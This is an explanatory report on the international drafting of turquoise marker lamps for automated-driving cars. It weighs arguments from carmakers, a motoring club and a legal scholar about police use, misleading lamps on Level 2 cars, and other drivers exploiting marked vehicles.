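A UN task force is writing an international regulation for automated driving system (ADS) marker lamps. Supporters first had to persuade governments that the lamps were practical, and in October 2023 experts from Germany and the carmakers' international association showed them a test car with turquoise lamps (UNECE, *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps*, 2023).

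In all the drafts, the lamps are blue-green and come on automatically when the automated driving system takes over. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a set of draft specifications from June by an international group of lighting experts, prohibits manual switching. It also sets separate brightness ranges for day and night, such as 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 by night for a front lamp. This should keep the lamp visible in sunshine and limit glare in the dark.

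The task force also wants the lamps to be visible from every direction. UNECE's *TF AVSR* (2025) reports that France, Japan and the European parts suppliers' association supported this at a UN meeting in October 2025, so that pedestrians and other road users, not only the police, could see the lamps. It is uncertain whether the final rules will achieve this. UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a proposal from September, would make the side lamps optional, though it calls for the front and rear lamps to be visible over the same angles as turn signals. It also calls for a steady light. A marker lamp that shares its place with a turn signal would go out on that side while the signal is flashing.

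The June specifications made front and rear lamps mandatory. The most important change in the working draft of 7 September, also by GTB, is that it covers lamps only "if fitted". The draft also includes a tentative statement that countries remain free to prohibit use of the lamps. A car might then have to switch its lamps off, or not have them at all, depending on where it was driving.

In September the task force also still had not settled which kinds of vehicle to include, how to define day and night, or whether to allow lamps on the roof. In July it had asked governments whether the lamps should work while a car is parked. This matters because a cyclist about to pass a robotaxi waiting at the kerb may want to know whether software could move it off at any moment. An earlier status report, UNECE's *TF AVSR*, also raised a possible conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

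The UN working party on lighting decided in April to continue the technical discussions. GlobalAutoRegs lists the working party's next session for 20 to 23 October 2026. The deadline for working documents was 27 July, so a draft still under revision in September probably came too late for approval at that session. Japan's expert had urged the working party to have the lamp rules ready by mid-2026, when the UN expected to finish its wider regulation on automated driving systems, but they were not ready by then.

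### Who should carry a mark

The German motoring club ADAC (2025) supports the lamps because drivers often use eye contact or a wave to agree on who goes first when right of way is unclear, for instance where a road narrows or near a breakdown. The person in the driver's seat of an automated car may wave someone through, but the gesture does not affect what the car does. A lamp would tell the other driver not to rely on the wave. ADAC wants the lamps to be visible from all sides and well away from the car's other signals, which is hard to reconcile with Mercedes's design of putting them inside the headlights and tail lights.

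Mercedes also argues that the lamps would help the police. If an officer saw someone watching a film at the wheel, a lit lamp would show that a Level 3 system was driving and that the person might be allowed to look away. This is probably the best practical argument for the lamps, because the officer has few other ways to tell.

But an optional lamp helps the officer only when it is lit. If no lamp is lit, the driver may be failing to supervise a Level 2 system, or using a Level 3 system in a car without lamps. The officer could treat an unlit lamp as a reason to stop the car only if every Level 3 car had to have working lamps. Both the Chinese draft and the September draft of the UN rules make the lamps optional. This may suit carmakers and governments that have doubts about the lamps, but it removes much of the benefit to the police.

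Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, is more concerned that a lit lamp may not mean a car is driving itself. *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* describes how Smith found new cars with turquoise lamps in a Chinese shopping mall, although they had only Level 2 systems. Smith takes no position on whether automated cars need a lamp, but argues that nobody can rely on the colour if other cars display it too. An officer wondering whether a sleeping driver should be awake would learn from the lamp only "maybe no but also maybe yes".

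While Level 3 cars are rare, a small share of Level 2 cars showing the same lamp can make it unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the 1,000 cars on a motorway are using a Level 3 system and 200 are using a Level 2 system. If only the Level 3 cars light a turquoise lamp, every lit lamp marks a car that is driving itself. If one in 20 of the Level 2 cars also lights one, half of the 20 lit lamps are wrong. If half of the Level 2 cars do so, 100 of the 110 lit lamps are wrong.

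Regulators therefore have reason to act before turquoise lights become common. Smith urges them to check new, imported and retrofitted vehicles. Retrofits may be the hardest to control, since an owner who wants to watch films behind the wheel of a Level 2 car has a motive to add turquoise lights. A rule against manual switches in new cars would not stop owners from wiring in their own.

Internet Info Agency reports that industry experts want a separate, standardised signal for Level 2 driver assistance, because the end of the blue lamps makes it harder to tell whether the car ahead is using it. A different colour would largely answer Smith's objection. But it is not obvious what other road users should do with the information, since they can still expect the Level 2 driver to supervise and to respond to a wave. The signal might also encourage other drivers to cut in, as the Chinese reports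 describe.

Another argument against marking Level 3 cars is that other drivers might exploit them. One GATEway participant thought that drivers would continually cut in front of a recognisable automated car because they would believe it could not crash into them. If this risk matters most, private cars should be left unmarked, perhaps with an electronic signal that only the police could read. The signal would help officers, but pedestrians still couldn't tell whether the person in the driver's seat was driving.

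The table shows which vehicles each view would mark.

| Main concern | Level 2 system on | Level 3 system on | Level 3 car driven manually | Robotaxi driving itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police need to know who may look away (Mercedes) | No | Yes | No | Only if someone is in the driver's seat |
| Gestures from the driver's seat may mean nothing (ADAC) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Turquoise must keep one meaning (Smith) | Never in turquoise | Allowed | No | Allowed |
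| Others want to know that assistance is on | Yes, with a separate signal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drivers may exploit marked cars | No | No | No | No |

None of these views supports marking a Level 3 car while a person is driving it, which rules out permanent labels on private cars. Some GATEway participants suggested painting all automated cars a particular colour or giving them a distinctive pattern. This would show that a car can drive itself, but it would mislead people whenever the owner was driving.

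Whether to fit a lamp matters less for robotaxis, because their roof sensors and company livery already make them easy to recognise, and people can exploit their caution without one. A lamp could still show whether the software or an employee was driving. A lamp adds more risk of exploitation for a private Level 3 car, which looks like any other car until the lamp comes on.
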